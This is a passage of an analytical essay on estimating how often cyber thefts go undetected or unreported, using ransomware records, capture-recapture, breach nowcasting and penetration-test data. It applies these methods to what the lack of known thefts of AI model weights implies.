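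The two routes aren't independent. An exchange that expects outsiders to expose a theft has more reason to disclose it first, so a high o tends to raise r. A careful spy is also hard for anyone to catch. Suppose half of spies are careless, with n at 0.9 and o at 0.2, and half are careful, with n at 0.1 and o at zero. The averages are the same as in the first row, but d is 0.26 instead of 0.28. That error is small compared with our uncertainty about n, r and o.

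### The attackers' own records

A thief knows about every theft that succeeded, including those the victim never reported. The best-known use of thieves' records began in July 2022, when the FBI's Tampa office secretly gained access to the control panel of the ransomware gang Hive. Over the next seven months, the bureau used the gang's systems to identify victims and offered more than 1,300 of them keys to unlock their files. At a press conference in January 2023, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, estimated that only about 20% of Hive's victims had gone to law enforcement (Rev, *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript*, 2023).

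The victims knew that their files were locked, so n is close to one and the 20% is an estimate of r. But it measures how often victims told the police, which may differ from how often they told the public. A hospital might report an attack to the police in confidence, or announce it to explain cancelled appointments without calling the FBI. The U.S. Department of Justice says the gang hit victims in over 80 countries, and the FBI may not have heard about every report to foreign police. Still, the error can't be large enough for most victims to have come forward.

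Victims of espionage probably report less often than Hive's victims did. A hospital locked out of its systems needs help at once, and the FBI could offer a decryption key, whereas a company whose design has been copied recovers nothing by reporting the theft.

Another ransomware group, DeadBolt, took payment in bitcoin, which left a nearly complete record of its income, but outsiders had to know which addresses to look at. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) used two techniques that may have found all of the victims' payments, and put the total at $2.47 million. That was 39 times the estimate based on two popular internet scan engines, which catalogue machines connected to the internet, so an outsider relying on those engines would have seen under 3% of the money. A value of 0.9 for o is therefore reasonable for a famous exchange whose addresses analysts have labelled, but far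 too high for payments between strangers.

For state espionage, the equivalent record would be a spy agency's list of its successes. Such lists occasionally leak, as when Vetrov gave France the KGB's documents, but even a leaked total may not help. A Washington Post article reprinted by the Daily Herald in 2013 reported that the US carried out 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, according to a secret budget, but gave few other details. To estimate d, someone would need the names of the targets, to check how many of the operations had become public, and a count of spying rather than of attacks meant to disrupt or destroy.

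### Overlapping lists

If two people compile lists of thefts independently, the overlap shows roughly how many both have missed. Biologists count animals with this method, called capture-recapture, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. They catch some animals, tag them and release them, then catch a second group and see what share of it has tags.

Suppose one list has 40 thefts, another has 30, and 24 appear on both. The first list contains 24 of the second list's 30 thefts, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all thefts, there were 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. Between them the lists name 46, so only four are missing. If the lists share only six thefts, the first contains just 20% of the second, and the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200. The lists then name 64 thefts and miss 136. In general,

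estimated total = (length of first list × length of second list) ÷ number on both

The estimate is too low if one compiler copies from another's list. Suppose there were 200 thefts and the first list has 40 of them. The second compiler finds 15 independently, three of which are on the first list, and then copies another 15 from it. The second list now has 30 thefts and shares 18 with the first, so the formula gives 67. The copied entries make both lists look more complete than they are. The estimate is also too low if some thefts are easy for everybody to find. If thefts on one list are less likely than other thefts to be on the second, the estimate is too high.

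*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. It used police reports, the cases of a leading firm that helps victims recover, and the websites where gangs publish data from victims who don't pay. For companies with more than 250 employees, the police reports covered 48 attacks, the recovery firm's cases 11 and the websites 19. Together, the three sources covered 57 different attacks.

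Ten of the recovery firm's 11 cases were also in the police reports. For these sources, the two-list formula gives 48 × 11 ÷ 10, or about 53 attacks in total, fewer than the 57 already known. Companies that hired the firm were evidently much more likely than others to go to the police, perhaps on the firm's advice.

A third list let the researchers allow for such links between pairs of lists. Using their preferred model, they estimated that 81 attacks on large companies were missing from all three lists, for a total of 138. About 41% of the attacks were on at least one list. (In the abstract, the researchers call this the share reported to the police, but the police had only 48 of the 138, or 35%.) The 95% interval for the missing attacks ran from 55 to 123, so the share on at least one list could be from about 32% to 51%.

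The choice of model matters even more. When Meurs and colleagues also allowed for a link between the police reports and the gangs' websites, the number of missing attacks rose from 81 to 169, and the share of attacks seen fell to 25%. Two standard tests for choosing between the simpler and more complicated models gave opposite results. Meurs and colleagues attributed the jump to unreliable data about small companies, and got 81 again when they left those companies out. That is a fair reason to prefer 81, but a national survey casts some doubt on that figure. The survey put the yearly risk of an attack on a large company at 3.2% over 2021 and 2022, compared with 1.3% from the lists. Some of the survey's cases may have been failed attempts or attacks on a supplier.

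Capture-recapture is harder to apply to espionage. Security firms and governments keep the names on their victim lists confidential, so outsiders can't match the lists. The lists are also far from random samples. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size* (2017) makes this objection to estimating hidden populations from police arrests and hospital admissions, which seldom draw from such a population at random. A spy whom current methods can't detect has no chance of being on any list, so the overlap between lists can't be used to count such spies. Capture-recapture can estimate how many detectable thefts the lists have missed, but its estimate is probably a minimum for all thefts.

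### Thefts that surface late

Insurers have to set money aside for losses that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) applies this idea to data breaches, which may come to light days, months or years after they happen. In the simplest version, an insurer knows of 12 breaches from last year. If 40% of the past breaches that eventually surfaced had done so by this stage, the insurer should expect 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 in total, with 18 still to surface.

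The calculation uses only the delays of breaches that eventually became public. A theft that never becomes public has no recorded delay, so it can't affect the 40%. Late discoveries can therefore help correct a recent count for thefts that haven't become public yet, but not for those that never will. A late discovery such as LuBian's proves that an earlier list was incomplete, but it doesn't show how many thefts are still missing.

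State espionage can go undetected for years. Digital Watch's *FBI says China’s Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans’ data* describes a Chinese state-backed campaign against telecommunications networks that began in 2019 and stayed hidden until 2024. Officials first identified nine American telecommunications companies as victims, but the known number of compromised American organisations later reached about 200. A list of victims made in 2023 would have included none of these organisations, and the first list after the discovery included about 5% of them.

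Once a campaign is known, an estimator can at least count how many of its victims have been named publicly. In the SolarWinds campaign, which US officials attribute to Russian intelligence, spies planted malicious code in an update to widely used network software. About 18,000 customers downloaded the update, but the spies exploited it at only about 100 companies, by the US government's count. *Wide-ranging SolarWinds probe sparks fear in Corporate America* (Bing, Prentice and Menn, 2021) reported that about two dozen affected companies had been named publicly more than nine months after the news broke. Most of the roughly 34 companies hit by Operation Aurora, the spying campaign that Google announced in January 2010, were also still undisclosed three weeks later, according to *Report Details Hacks Targeting Google, Others* (Dissent, 2010).

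Two dozen out of 100 is about 24%, which is probably the most relevant figure for state spying on companies. It may be slightly high, because some of the companies named may only have installed the bad update. More importantly, it is the chance that a victim becomes known once investigators have uncovered the campaign. If they uncover only half of such campaigns, d is about 12%. Nobody knows what share they uncover, and a theft from a single AI developer might not belong to a wider campaign.

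### Deliberate tests and sudden scrutiny

An organisation can measure n by having its own people break in. The US Defense Department did this in the 1990s, and *Information Security* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, gives the results. Testers from one of its agencies launched 38,000 attacks on the department's systems over the internet, and 65%, or about 24,700, succeeded. The targets detected 988 of those (4%) and reported 267 of the 988 (27%), or about one successful attack in 93. So n was 0.04, and r, here the share of detected attacks reported within the department, was 0.27.

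GAO wrote that one in 150 successful attacks was reported, but the 267 reports fit that ratio better if failed attacks are counted too. An archived abstract of GAO's *Information Security* gives the ratio as one in 500. The department's units officially reported 559 attacks in 1995, and GAO repeated an estimate that the true number might be 250,000, or about 450 times as many. Multiplying the reported attacks by 150 would give 84,000, and multiplying by 93 would give 52,000. When d is around 1%, a small disagreement about it changes the estimate by a factor of five.

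Those detection rates are thirty years old and are weak evidence about AI developers today, but the method is still good. A developer could hire testers to smuggle out a dummy file the size of its model and count how often its staff noticed. If staff noticed 5 of 20 attempts, n would be about 0.25, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.09 to 0.49. The result would apply to thieves like the testers. A state with more time and better tools would be harder to notice, so the test would probably overestimate n for the thief the developer fears most.

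The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen made it possible to estimate how much corporate fraud normally stays hidden. After the scandal at its client Enron brought the firm down, new auditors, journalists and investors examined the books of its other clients. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared the frauds that came to light at these companies with those at companies that had used other auditors. They counted only frauds that had begun before the scandal, and assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups. Frauds emerged about a third as often at the companies with other auditors (95% interval 24% to 45%). This suggests that normal scrutiny catches at most about a third of frauds, since the extra scrutiny may have missed some too. If the extra scrutiny found 80% of the frauds, normal scrutiny would catch about 26%.

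Something like this nearly happened for computer intrusions. After SolarWinds, the SEC wrote to hundreds of companies that might have been affected and asked about any other breach since October 2019. A consultant who worked with dozens of the recipients told Bing and colleagues that most companies had unreported breaches in that time. Answering was voluntary, and the SEC offered no amnesty for the other breaches, so companies with the most to hide had good reason not to answer fully. Even complete answers would have measured only r.

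### When d is uncertain

This evidence leaves a wide range for d when a state steals model weights. A pessimist might set n and r both at 0.2 and o at 0.05, which makes d about 0.09, while an optimist might set n at 0.8, r at 0.6 and o at 0.1, which makes d about 0.53. General figures don't narrow this range. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, but that covers incidents of every kind, and the share varies with the victim's revenue and industry.

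When d, the share of incidents that become known, is uncertain, dividing the known rate by a middle value of d gives too low an estimate of the true rate. Suppose d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and the known rate of some kind of spying is 0.02 per firm-year. The true rate is then either 0.2 or 0.04, with an average of 0.12, six times the known rate. Dividing by the average d of 0.3 gives only 0.067, or 3.3 times the known rate. The average of 1/d is larger than 1 divided by the average d because 1/d grows increasingly quickly as d approaches zero.

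The factor of six holds only if the estimator still finds both values of d equally likely after seeing the count. If other evidence makes a true rate of 0.04 three times as likely as 0.2, the average falls to 0.08, or four times the known rate. But if the estimator gives a 10% chance to a d of 0.01, that possibility alone contributes 10 to the average multiplier. Because the average depends so heavily on the lowest plausible value of d, it is better to publish the range of true rates along with it.

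For the exchanges, the problem is very small. If d is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1, the average of 1/d is 1.06, while dividing 1 by the average d, 0.95, gives 1.05. The problem doesn't arise when someone predicts known thefts from a true rate, because they multiply by d, and using the average d gives the right answer.

### What silence is worth

The lower d is, the less the lack of any confirmed theft of a leading model's weights proves. Compare a true rate of 0.05 thefts per firm-year with one of 0.005. Over 20 firm-years, the first predicts one theft on average and the second a tenth of one. If thefts occur independently, the chance that none becomes known in T firm-years is

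e^(−λ × d × T)

| d | Chance of silence if λ = 0.05 | Chance of silence if λ = 0.005 | How strongly silence favours the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 90% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 0.55 | 58% | 95% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 98% | 1.2 to 1 |

Someone who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely should, after 20 firm-years without a known theft, give the lower rate a probability of 71% if every theft becomes known (d = 1), but only 54% if one in five does (d = 0.2). Favouring the lower rate by 10 to 1 would take about 51 firm-years without a known theft in the first case and about 256 in the second. For four developers, that is about 13 years and 64 years.

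Silence is also evidence about d. If the true rate is 0.05, the chance of 20 silent firm-years is 90% when d is 0.1 and 61% when d is 0.5. Someone who initially thought those two values of d equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 60%. The lack of news is therefore evidence both that thefts are rare and that we wouldn't hear about them.

Most of these firm-years are recent, which weakens the evidence further. If only half of the thefts that will eventually surface have done so by now, a d of 0.2 is effectively 0.1, and the absence of known thefts favours the lower rate by less than 1.1 to 1.

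A government could learn more than the public from an absence of reported thefts if developers had to tell it in confidence about every theft they noticed. In the government's calculation, r would then be 1. With n at 0.5 and o at 0.1, as in the spying example, d would be 0.55, the middle row of the table. Twenty firm-years without a report would still be weak evidence, because the developers would miss half of any thefts.
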